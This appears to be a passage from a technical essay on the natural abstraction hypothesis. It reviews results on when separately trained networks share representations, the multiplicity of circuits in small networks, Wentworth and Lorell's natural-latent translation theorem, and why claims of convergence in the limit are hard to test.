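This is a strong result, but a linear transformation can still blend variables. For example, one network may store the logarithms of speed ω and temperature T, while another stores the logarithms of ω²T and ωT³. Each pair is an invertible linear transformation of the other, so the theorem treats the two networks as equivalent. It therefore doesn't establish claim 1b, that such blends are not natural abstractions. It also covers only the representation just before the output, not the earlier layers.

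### When predictions nearly agree

The theorem assumes that two networks give exactly the same probabilities, but training on more data usually only brings their probabilities closer together. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that the networks' representations need not be nearly equivalent when their probabilities are close as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the usual measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the one most closely tied to how networks are trained.

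Their construction arranges inputs in clusters, one for each label, and then makes a second network with the clusters in a different order. Both networks give the correct label the highest probability, but they differ in which label comes second. As the lists of numbers g(y) grow in size, the probabilities of the other labels shrink towards zero in both networks, so this difference hardly affects the divergence, which fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the size of the lists rose from 3 to 18. Over the same range, a score for linear similarity, which is 1 for equivalent representations, stayed at or below 0.001.

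The construction depends on labels that are close to certain. If the true distribution instead gives every label a fixed, positive probability on every input, and the network can represent this distribution exactly, then getting closer to it eventually determines all the log odds, and with them the representation up to a linear transformation. But many training sets assign a single correct label to each input. A network of this kind can approach certainty without ever reaching it, and Nielsen and colleagues show that two networks can come arbitrarily close to a perfect score on such data with representations that are far from equivalent.

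They found a similar pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They restricted the representation to two numbers to plot it. In one network, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in a second, between cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their similarity score was only 0.55. This pair illustrates the mechanism but not the theorem itself, because the divergence between the networks was about 1.1, far from zero.

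Nielsen and colleagues also constructed a different measure of distance, under which networks that are close enough must have similar representations. It compares log probabilities across the labels, so a disagreement about very unlikely labels still counts. If two networks are within ε of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of numbers in each representation. This bound is informative only when it is below 1. For a representation of two numbers, ε must be below 0.25, but the two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. A representation of a thousand numbers would need ε below 0.0005. In a simpler artificial task, wider networks were closer together on this measure and had more similar representations. That is encouraging for the limit of model size, but it does not show what more data would do.

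### Different learners on the same population

Two learners can each converge to a limit, but to different ones. The simplest reason is that one can represent concepts that the other cannot. Achille and Soatto argue that standard feed-forward networks cannot capture the concept of an even number, regardless of their size or how much data they receive. Such a network divides its inputs into finitely many regions of simple shape, which is not enough to separate all the even numbers from all the odd ones. Transformers and recurrent networks could encode the concept in principle, but not with current training methods.

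Learners with different assumptions can diverge in the same way. Suppose the data come from two Laplace groups, and one analyst fits Gaussian groups while another fits Laplace groups. As the data grow, the Laplace model settles on two groups because it is correct, while the Gaussian model keeps adding groups. Both analysts end up with the right distribution for the data, so comparing their predictions would not reveal the difference.

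Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a way to separate what more data can fix from what it cannot. They model a network's representation of an object as

A × (Z ⊙ M) + η,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Z is a list of zeros and ones recording which attributes the object has, such as being an animal or being red. M says how much weight the network gives each attribute, A turns the attributes into the network's internal numbers, and η is noise from having seen too few examples. (M and A are different quantities here from those in the theorem about labels.)

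Only Z depends on the object alone. In experiments with common English words, language models and text-embedding models agreed more about frequent words, and the results suggested that the noise η shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of a word's frequency. A word ten times as common would then have about a third of the noise. With unlimited data η could vanish, but A and M would still depend on the architecture and the training objective. Subtracting each model's average representation and rescaling the result removed some of this difference and made the models consistently more alike.

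On this account, good networks should largely represent the same objects as similar, because similar objects share many attributes, but they may still differ in how they arrange objects overall. This convergence is weaker than having the same representation, and perhaps more plausible. But the model assumes that all networks learn the same attributes Z, which is close to what someone arguing for the natural abstraction hypothesis needs to show. The evidence is consistent with that assumption but doesn't rule out learners that divide objects into different attributes.

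### Many circuits in one small network

A last difficulty remains even with a single network whose behaviour is completely known. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute simple functions of two bits and counted how many explanations of each network passed the usual tests in interpretability research. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A training set can cover all four combinations of inputs, apart from a little random noise that the researchers added to the bits.

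They searched in two directions. In the circuit-first search, they listed the sub-networks, or *circuits*, and kept those that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activity. In the algorithm-first search, they started with a combination of gates that computes XOR and looked for neurons that might carry out its intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied the neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted.

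| Search | Explanations of the XOR network | Median number as each hidden layer grows from 2 to 5 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 circuits with about 536 readings each, or 45,543 in all | 38 to 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 159 perfect matches for just two candidate algorithms | 8 to 3,700 |

None of the networks, whatever their size, had exactly one circuit with one interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds for the larger networks, because Méloux and colleagues skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

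One of the listed circuits shows how this happens. Its output neuron depends on two earlier neurons, P and Q. The output is 0 whenever P is on, and 1 when P is off and Q is on. We can read this as "not P" or as "Q and not P". These differ only when P and Q are both off. None of the four possible inputs produces that state, so more data cannot distinguish the two readings. Copying values from one run into another is a stricter test because it can create states that no input produces, but it still left 159 matches.

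The totals probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. "Not P" and "Q and not P" are different gates, but few people would call them different theories of the network. But both candidate algorithms had perfect matches, and the same algorithm could be located in different groups of neurons. The network's activity is itself definite, and the ambiguity comes from summarising it as an algorithm. Researchers hope to compare summaries of this kind between networks and with human concepts.

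Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it predicts and controls the network's behaviour. That may be enough for repairing a single network, but it helps the natural abstraction hypothesis less. If many incompatible explanations fit each of two networks, finding one that fits both is weak evidence that the networks work in the same way.

Their results don't settle what happens in large networks. The number of explanations rose steeply with network size, which suggests that large networks would have even more. But it fell as they trained a network of fixed size on more gates at once, up to four, after which there was no statistically significant change. Large language models have far more neurons and also learn far more tasks, so the two effects would work against each other, and nobody can list all the circuits in such a model. In a network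 somewhat larger than the ones trained on gates, which learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. They accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but argue that anyone who expects this has to show why.

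## Natural latents and guarantees that tolerate error

Two learners with unlimited data can make identical predictions and still use different latent variables, as with the blends of speed and temperature. In their September 2025 paper on natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell ask when an agent in this situation can be sure that its own latent variable is a function of another agent's, without knowing which latent the other agent uses. They answer with two conditions, each of which allows for an error measured in bits.

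### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob both observe two variables, X₁ and X₂, and each explains them with a latent variable Λ. Alice's latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* Given the latent, the observables are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy.* Each observable fixes the latent by itself: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

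Mediation requires the latent to include everything the two observables have in common, and redundancy stops it from including anything else. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium very nearly meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk don't help predict those in a distant one.

Earlier versions of the theory used a weaker form of redundancy, in which leaving out any one observable loses little information about the latent. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* gives the example of a loaded die, where 999 rolls reveal about as much about the bias as 1,000 do. With only two observables, leaving one out means relying on the other, so the difference between the weaker and stronger forms matters mainly when there are more than two.

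In real systems the conditions rarely hold exactly. The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information the observables still carry about each other given the latent. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), where H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about the latent, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁. If ε bits remain, the best guess of the latent is wrong with probability at most ε/2. But a low probability of error doesn't guarantee low uncertainty. If a guess fails once in a thousand times and each failure leaves a million bits unknown, the average uncertainty is about a thousand bits.

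These error terms can describe abstractions at finite distances, which the telephone theorem could not. Wentworth and Lorell mention chains in which one part of the state almost certainly survives a given number of steps while the rest gets scrambled. The two-bit message is such a chain when its better bit flips once in a million steps. That bit's starting value is a natural latent between the first player and the one 1,000 steps later, with a redundancy error of about 0.011 bits and a negligible mediation error. Between players ten million steps apart, the natural latent is empty.

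### The translation theorem

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The idea behind the "if" part is that everything X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's latent. Alice's latent is part of what they share, because she can read it from either observable. Wentworth and Lorell prove the "if" part by manipulating diagrams of which variables depend on which, and the diagrams' errors add up. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* recasts the proof in terms of entropy. An entropy argument has three steps. In these steps, ε_red is the redundancy error of Alice's latent Λ_A, and ε_med is the mediation error of Bob's latent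 Λ_B.

1. The uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's splits into what X₁ would resolve and what would remain after that: H(Λ_A | Λ_B) = I(Λ_A; X₁ | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X₁, Λ_B). The last term is at most ε_red, because X₁ alone leaves no more than that.
2. X₂ also gives Alice's latent to within ε_red bits. So X₁ can't reveal much more about her latent than it reveals about X₂: I(Λ_A; X₁ | Λ_B) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ_B) + ε_red.
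3. Bob's latent mediates, so I(X₂; X₁ | Λ_B) is at most ε_med.

Adding these up gives H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red. The two latents belong to different models, but the bound holds for any joint distribution consistent with both.

For the "only if" part, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might choose. Bob could choose X₁ itself, since conditioning on X₁ trivially makes X₁ and X₂ independent, and he could choose X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. The premise that Alice's latent mediates is needed because she could otherwise choose a constant, which is a function of anything and carries no information.

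When both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so they carry the same information. But the theorem does not solve the problem of blended summaries. Suppose speed and temperature are all that the patches of a gear have in common. Speed alone is not a natural latent, because the patches still share a temperature once their speed is known. Speed and temperature together are a natural latent, but so is any invertible blend of the two.

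### A coin with two possible biases

Wentworth and Lorell's worked example is a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, mostly because of coins whose bias is close to one half. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

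The effect of batch size is easier to see with only two possible biases. Suppose the probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, each equally likely, and let the bias be the latent. Mediation is exact for batches of any size, because the flips are independent given the bias. For redundancy, we need the uncertainty about the bias after seeing one batch. If a batch of n flips contains k heads, the odds in favour of 0.6 are

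(0.6/0.4)^k × (0.4/0.6)^(n − k) = 1.5^(2k − n).

Seven heads in ten flips give odds of about 5 to 1, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. Averaging this uncertainty over all possible numbers of heads gives the redundancy error.

| Flips in each batch | Chance that the majority in one batch points to the right bias (ties broken at random) | Uncertainty about the bias after one batch | Theorem's limit on the uncertainty given Bob's latent |
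|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 0.75 bits | 1.51 bits |
| 100 | 98% | 0.083 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 1,000 | All but about 1 in 12 billion | 0.0000000004 bits | 0.0000000007 bits |

With ten flips the limit is useless, since there was only 1 bit of uncertainty about the bias to begin with. With 100 flips, it guarantees that Bob's latent leaves at most 0.17 bits of uncertainty about the bias, even if he has no notion of bias and simply uses the whole first batch as his latent. Beyond 100 flips, the error halves with about every 33 additional flips.

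This rapid improvement depends on the two biases being well separated. In Carol's example the latent also has only two values, but the bias can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between them. The error therefore shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of flips, so reducing it from 0.058 to about 0.006 bits would take batches of 100,000 flips.

### How small the errors can be

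An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be read with certainty from both observables, and the observables are independent given that quantity. A little noise can prevent this. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* considers a fair bit and a copy of it, where an independent coin flip replaces the copy 1 per cent of the time. The two bits still share 0.955 bits of mutual information, but nothing informative can be read with certainty from both.

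The sensors are much noisier. The gear's direction mediates between them exactly, but one reading leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the direction, so the theorem's limit is 0.94 bits out of a possible 1. The guarantee is weak because Bob could use a quite different latent. In the rival model where the first sensor is always right, the latent is the first reading.

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, from July 2026, works out how small the errors can be together. It uses a more lenient redundancy error, I(Λ; X₂ | X₁), which is what the second observable adds about the latent for someone who already has the first. For any latent and any two observables, the two errors of this kind satisfy

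I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

The last term is the mediation error. When it is zero, the redundancy errors add up to the information the latent carries about the observables minus the information the observables share. The gear's direction carries 0.74 bits about the two readings, which share 0.32 bits, so the redundancy errors total 0.42 bits.

For some latents, more data does not remove these errors. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls of the same die, and the latent is the exact bias, which varies continuously. Bob's run doubles Alice's data and so halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit of information no matter how many rolls she already had. The analysis also covers two normally distributed variables. As their correlation approaches 1, no latent can bring the larger of its two kinds of error below about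 a fifth of a bit. That error is small compared with the information the variables share, which grows without limit. But because it remains, a latent can be almost perfectly natural if it takes distinct values, such as one of two biases, but not if it varies continuously.

A disadvantage of the lenient error is that a latent padded with random noise can pass the lenient test, because X₂ adds nothing about the noise, even though neither observable reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to show that whenever some latent passes the lenient test, a function of the data passes the strict one. Their 2025 proof relied on the faulty resampling bound. In August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof, produced with the help of language models and checked by computer, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. It shows that the strict errors of the best such function total at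 most 1,771 times the total lenient errors of any latent. Contributors soon reduced this factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is about 2. With a factor of 96, if a latent's lenient errors total 0.001 bits, some function of the data has strict errors totalling less than 0.1 bits.

### Agents that learned from different samples

In the coin example, the finite data are the flips of a single coin, and Alice and Bob both know in advance that half of all coins have a bias of 0.4 and half have a bias of 0.6. The error terms allow for a limited number of flips, and so for a latent that the observables reveal imperfectly, but not for a limited number of coins from which to learn how common each bias is. If Alice learned from twenty coins and Bob from twenty others, they would probably estimate these frequencies differently and so give different probabilities to the same pair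 of batches. The theorem would then not apply, so it would not guarantee translation, although translation would probably work well in this case.

The premise requires Alice and Bob to agree only on the distribution over X₁ and X₂, and they can disagree about everything else. That distribution doesn't have to be the true one, but it does have to be exactly the same for both.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024) gives a counterexample in which two distributions are close in Kullback–Leibler divergence but have very different natural latents. A channel takes in a million random bits, X₁, and puts out a million bits, X₂. The output is a copy of the input if the channel works and unrelated to it if the channel is broken. Alice is almost sure that it works and Bob is almost sure that it is broken, but each gives the other possibility a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one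 in 10¹⁵. The divergence between their distributions is then only about 50 bits in either direction. Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message and Bob's is empty, although each is natural under its owner's distribution to within about a billionth of a bit.

The guarantee fails because each error is an average weighted by one agent's probabilities. If the channel works, Bob's empty latent leaves a million shared bits unexplained. Bob thinks the channel is so unlikely to work that this case adds almost nothing to his average error, but Alice assigns that case nearly all her probability.

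Some readers of the counterexample doubted that slightly different training sets would produce a gap like this. They seem to be right about anything that both agents have observed. If Bob saw even one output that matched its input in all million places, he would conclude that the channel worked, because a broken one would do this with probability 2^(−1,000,000). But such a disagreement can persist where an agent has no relevant data, and finite training sets leave out rare things.

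One partial repair is to be more selective about which natural latent to use. The work that presents the counterexample also shows that a latent built by resampling each observable, given the others, can change only by a bounded amount when the distribution changes. It calls the bound mediocre because it gets worse as the number of variables grows. In the channel example, Alice and Bob would still disagree about how likely each value of such a latent is, but they would agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the message.

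*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* does not require models to make the same predictions. It considers a weighted average of several models, such as different models of share prices. If one latent is approximately natural for the average, and stays so when the weights change, then it is approximately natural for every model in the average. This condition would fail if one of the models produced random prices, because giving that model more weight would change which latent was natural. Someone who has all the models could use this result to check a proposed latent, but it gives no reason to expect that separately trained models will meet the condition.

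Another approach avoids probabilities altogether by replacing entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. According to the write-up of the entropy proof, almost the same steps work. The agents then don't need to share a distribution, but they must share one particular set of observations. This is closer to two networks trained on the same finite dataset. However, no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and the argument still doesn't cover agents that learned from different samples. None of these results gives a limit, based on the sizes of two separate training samples, on how far apart the resulting latents can be.

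### The choice of variables

Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂, because a different division can change the answer, as with the two particles. Suppose two people measure the same stick precisely, with independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance. If X₁ and X₂ are their two readings, the length to the nearest centimetre is an approximate natural latent. If X₁ and X₂ are instead the average and the difference of the readings, they are independent of each other, so an empty latent is exactly natural.

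Wentworth's reply about the local structure of physics works well here, because each reading comes from one person at one moment, while the average exists only after someone has combined the readings. Many reasonable divisions also lead to the same latent. For example, any way of sorting a coin's flips into two large groups gives the same bias.

Locality does not determine how large the pieces should be, though. For a die rolled 1,000 times, Wentworth and Lorell recommend using two batches of 500 rolls as the observables instead of 1,000 single rolls, because their error bound grows with the number of observables. The choice matters more for an animal. A single atom doesn't reveal whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" fails the redundancy condition over atoms. Half an animal usually does reveal this, but the two halves of a dog also share a breed, a size and a coat colour, so "dog"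 fails to mediate between them. Any natural latent over the halves would be much more specific than the everyday concept.

### The cost of translation

If H(Λ_A | Λ_B) is zero, some function turns Bob's latent into Alice's, but computing it may be impractical. Suppose both observables contain the same string s of 2,000 random bits, along with unrelated noise. Alice's latent is s, and Bob's is π(s), where π is a one-way permutation, a one-to-one function that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Both latents meet both conditions exactly, and each is a function of the other, but computing Alice's from Bob's could take longer than the age of the universe.

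Wentworth and Lorell promise translation only in principle, and they acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. A stronger reply is available for agents that use their latents to make predictions. If Bob can quickly generate a typical X₂ from his latent, Alice can apply her function f₂ to it. When the natural latent is exact, the result is her own latent, so the translation is fast if f₂ is fast. In the example, Bob cannot generate X₂ from π(s), because X₂ contains s and he would have to reverse π to find it. Although his latent makes the observables independent, as the theorem requires, he can't use it to predict them.

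This reply applies to models that can generate the observables from their latents. An image classifier maps pictures to labels, and it may be unable to generate pictures from its internal numbers. Its representation could therefore contain everything Alice's latent does, but in a form that would take far too long to decode.

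## Why a claim about the limit is hard to test

Without a bound that depends on sample size, the hypothesis can claim only that learners agree eventually. Let D(n) be the disagreement between two learners after each has trained on n examples, on a scale where 0 means that their representations are equivalent. The claim is that D(n) falls below any threshold, however small, and stays there once n is large enough. No experiment can refute this or establish it:

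1. The claim does not specify how large n has to be.
2. An experiment measures D at a finite number of sample sizes.
3. If every measurement shows strong disagreement, D might still fall to zero beyond the largest sample, so the claim survives.
4. If every measurement shows near-perfect agreement, D might still rise beyond the largest sample, so the claim remains unproved.
5. If the claim includes a bound, such as D(n) ≤ 5/√n for every n, one reliable measurement above the bound refutes it.

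The possibility in step 4 is realistic. In the mouse brain data that Cai and colleagues used, an analyst who had stopped at the first 100 cells would have reported success and missed the later rise in the number of cell types.

The bound in step 5 has to be fully specified to be testable. At 10,000 examples it allows a disagreement of at most 0.05, so a measured disagreement of 0.2 refutes it. But if the claim is only that D(n) ≤ C/√n for some constant C, its defenders can accommodate the 0.2 by setting C to 20, and a later reading of 0.1 at a million examples by setting C to 100. A steady downward trend is still some evidence of convergence, but only for someone who assumes that such trends continue.

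A similar problem affects the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI systems become more capable as developers spend more computation on training them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two versions of it. The weak version is that a model's error on new data falls as a power of the computation, with an exponent in a stated range, and a flattening curve would refute it. The strong version is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as computation increases, which they consider unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. They also find the weak version uninteresting by itself, because people care about error rates mainly as a sign of ability. A bound on D(n) would likewise be uninteresting by itself if D did not track whether two learners share concepts.

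### Learning without knowing when

Eventual success follows the logic of identification in the limit, from Gold's 1967 work, in which a learner must settle on the right answer after finitely many observations. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) gives a modern statement, in which a learner learns a class of functions if it does this for every function in the class and every order of presentation that eventually covers all the inputs.

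Suppose a lamp changes colour a finite number of times, and a learner always guesses that the present colour is permanent. The learner is certain to be right after the last change, but nobody watching the lamp can tell whether that change has happened yet. Similarly, a network that has reached its final abstraction could look the same as one that will revise its abstraction after another million examples.

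Gold also described two stricter standards, according to the encyclopedia entry *Language identification in the limit*. In finite identification, the learner has to announce at some point that its answer is correct. The lamp's observer could do this after the third change if they knew that the lamp changes exactly three times. In fixed-time identification, the learner has to be right by a deadline set in advance. The observer could do this if they knew that all the changes come in the first 1,000 seconds. In both cases, the observer needs knowledge about the lamp that they cannot get by watching it.

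Sometimes even eventual success is impossible. Gold proved that no algorithm can learn, in the limit, every function that a computer can evaluate on all inputs, if it sees only inputs and outputs. An adversary can defeat any proposed learner as follows:

1. Show the learner a run of zeros. The function might be zero from here on, so a successful learner must eventually predict that the next value is 0.
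2. As soon as it does, make the next value 1.
3. Go back to showing zeros, and repeat.

The learner makes infinitely many mistakes. Yet the sequence is computable, because the adversary produces it by running the learner's own algorithm.

Restricting the class of functions can make learning possible again. Papazov and Flammarion prove that an algorithm can learn all functions computable in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They also show that an algorithm can learn every computable function if each example includes a rough upper limit on how long the computation took. So whether a learner converges depends on which functions it might have to learn and on what information the data include.

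### No rate holds for every distribution

The natural abstraction hypothesis might be testable if we could prove a rate of convergence that holds whatever the world is like. For the related problem of classification, a theorem from 1982 shows that no such rate exists. The *Bayes error* is the lowest error rate anyone could achieve with full knowledge of the population distribution. Some classification rules approach the Bayes error on every distribution as the data grow, but none does so at a specified rate on every distribution, as Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi explain in *Slow Rates of Convergence* (1996).

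Devroye (1982) gives the proof in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error for Finite Sample Size*. For any classification rule, any Bayes error R* between 0 and ½, and any sequence of positive numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution with Bayes error R* on which the rule's error exceeds R* + aₙ for infinitely many sample sizes n.

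A simplified case shows the difficulty. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of object, each with a fixed label, "yes" or "no", chosen by a coin flip. A learner can't infer the label of one kind from the labels of others, so it is wrong about half the time on kinds it has not seen. Now let the probability that a random object belongs to the k-th kind or a later one be 1/(1 + log₂ k). Half of all objects are then of the first kind, and about 9 per cent are of the 1,024th kind or a later one. The learner's error rate is about 8 per cent after a thousand examples, 3.5 per cent after a million and 2 per cent after a billion. It would fall even more slowly if the probability were spread more thinly over the rare kinds.

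The distribution in Devroye's theorem stays the same as the sample size n grows. Many other lower bounds take the worst distribution separately for each sample size, as Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out. Antos and Lugosi explain that the worst distribution for a thousand examples might be harmless for a million, so such bounds leave open the possibility that the error falls exponentially fast on every individual distribution. Devroye's theorem rules out that possibility for rules in general.

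Estimating the distribution itself can be harder still. One measure of error is *total variation*, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. If numbers are drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, the observed frequencies give probability 1 to the set of numbers drawn, while the true distribution gives that set probability 0, so the total variation is 1 however large the sample. Devroye and Györfi (2002) report in *Nonparametric Density Estimation* that even for more sophisticated methods, each has some distribution on which its error stays above ¼ at every sample size. By this measure, unlimited data do not always bring a learner close to the population distribution, so two agents would need some other reason to agree on it.

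Assumptions about the world can restore a guaranteed rate of convergence. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new object the label of the most similar object seen so far. Psaltis et al. (1994), in *On the Finite Sample Performance of the Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, note that it can converge arbitrarily slowly, even when objects differ along a single dimension, unless the distribution is smooth. With smoothness, similar objects have similar chances of each label, so every example is informative about its neighbours, which was not true of the coin-flip labels. The argument that chaos erases most details of a gas is also an assumption about the world, but it concerns what is worth knowing at a distance, not how many examples a learner needs to find it.

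Devroye's theorem is about accuracy, but two learners can agree without being accurate. For example, two copies of a program that ignores its data agree perfectly from the start. A universal rate of agreement is therefore possible, but only for learners whose agreement doesn't depend on their environment. Under the hypothesis, learners agree because each has found the same structure in its environment. If that structure includes which objects belong to which category, the theorem applies to it, and a rate can be guaranteed only by making assumptions about the environment.

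### Explaining away a failed test

Even a claim with a stated rate yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions. If two networks trained on gearboxes disagree more than the bound allows, a defender of the hypothesis can blame one of those assumptions instead.

| Defence | How it might run for the gearbox | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | The gearbox rarely warmed up in training, so one network ignored temperature | Agreement once both networks have seen a number of warm runs fixed in advance |
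| Wrong variables | The researchers looked for information shared between averages and differences, not between patches of metal | A rule for dividing up the system, chosen before anyone saw the result |
| System outside the intended class | One network merely memorised its training runs | A definition of the class that excludes memorisers whether or not they agree with anything |
| Bad measuring tool | The score compared neurons one by one and missed a match | A demonstration that the score also fails on two networks known to be equivalent |

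Each of these could be true. For example, a score that reported disagreement after two neurons had merely swapped places would be demonstrably faulty. Blaming the score would then be a legitimate defence, because anyone could check the fault without assuming that the hypothesis is true. The defender would also have to accept the result from a corrected score. But a defence that is adopted only after a failure and makes no new prediction protects the hypothesis by removing some of its content.

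The third defence is particularly easy to abuse because the class of systems the claim covers is vague. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner reported that Wentworth's working definition was distributed systems produced by local selection pressures. This plausibly includes brains and trained networks, but without a test for membership, a defender could exclude any system that turned out to have strange concepts.

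Choosing a measure after seeing the results can also create an apparent finding. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe work by Schaeffer and colleagues on arithmetic abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly in larger language models. The jump disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for close answers instead of only for fully correct ones. They could also produce apparent jumps in vision models by choosing a suitable measure. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend using several measures and, ideally, registering predictions about them in advance. The same precautions would help with claims about convergence.

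### A plateau that does not last

A good measure can still mislead if the experiment stops too soon. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, July 2026) gives an exact solution for a small network in which this happens.

The network's inputs represent squares and circles, each either red or blue. One layer of weights turns an input into an internal representation, and a second turns that representation into an output, with no nonlinear steps. Training reduces the squared error continuously, with a penalty on large output weights. To make the equations solvable, Yang and colleagues assume that the output weights are always the best for the current representation. They also assume that the data are symmetric in the two values of each concept.

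Subtracting the average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives an arrow for shape among red objects. Doing the same for blue objects gives a second arrow. Yang and colleagues define "abstraction" as the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. This usage comes from neuroscience and refers to how consistently a network represents one concept, not how much detail a summary discards. A shape detector trained only on red objects works on blue ones to the extent that the arrows are aligned.

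Each class's average representation includes a part that depends on shape and an interaction part, which has one value for red squares and blue circles and the opposite value for the other two classes. The arrow for red objects is proportional to the shape part plus the interaction part, and the arrow for blue objects to the shape part minus the interaction part. If S and I are the squared lengths of the two parts, which are at right angles to each other, the alignment is

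α = (S − I)/(S + I).

Early in training, both S and I grow exponentially, at rates that depend on how strongly each part features in the inputs and the targets (the outputs the network should give). If shape features more strongly, S pulls far ahead and α approaches 1. Once S is large, its growth slows to roughly the square root of time. The interaction part keeps growing exponentially for longer, catches up somewhat, and then slows in the same way. If r is the initial growth rate of I divided by that of S, the final alignment is

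α_∞ = (1 − √r)/(1 + √r).

For example, when r = ¼, the final alignment is ⅓. The table gives the alignment in this case, calculated from the exact solution, with S and I both starting at a small value κ. The scale is set so that growth slows at around 1. One unit of time is how long S takes to grow 2.7-fold at the start.

| Training time | κ = 10⁻³ | κ = 10⁻⁶ | κ = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
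| 40 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Unlimited | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A researcher who trained the network in the last column for 100 units and checked it at 10, 40 and 100 would find almost perfect alignment every time. They would naturally conclude that training had settled, even though most of the alignment was about to disappear. A colleague who trained the same architecture on the same data, but with larger starting weights, would already have seen the decline, so the two would disagree.

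Yang and colleagues prove that the time spent near perfect alignment grows in proportion to log(1/κ), so a small enough κ can make it arbitrarily long. In the table's example, the alignment stays above 0.95 for about 12 units of time when κ is 10⁻³, 45 when it is 10⁻⁶ and 103 when it is 10⁻¹². The limiting alignment therefore depends on the order in which the starting scale κ goes to zero and training time goes to infinity. It is 1 if κ goes to zero first, but 0.33 for every κ if time goes to infinity first. A claim about alignment "in the limit" must specify this order to have a definite meaning here.

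The result concerns longer training on a fixed dataset, so it doesn't show that more data would have the same effect. It also compares two directions inside a single network, not two networks. The decline requires an interaction part in both the inputs and the targets. With clean labels for shape and colour, the targets have no interaction part, so r is zero and the final alignment is perfect. Yang and colleagues suggest that the interaction part can be significant when a model predicts the next word, because its targets are samples from a distribution.

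Some of the behaviour carries over to more realistic networks. In a deep image network trained on pictures of coloured shapes, alignment rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. In small image networks with 20 random seeds, larger starting weights lowered the maximum alignment, as the theory predicts.

The type of unit also affects the endpoint. In very wide networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, clean labels no longer guarantee perfect alignment. Under some further symmetry assumptions, the final alignment is perfect only if the interaction part is no stronger than the shape part in the inputs. As the interaction part grows much stronger, the alignment approaches −1. A linear network and a ReLU network trained on the same inputs and clean labels can therefore end with opposite alignments.

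### The programme's own experiments

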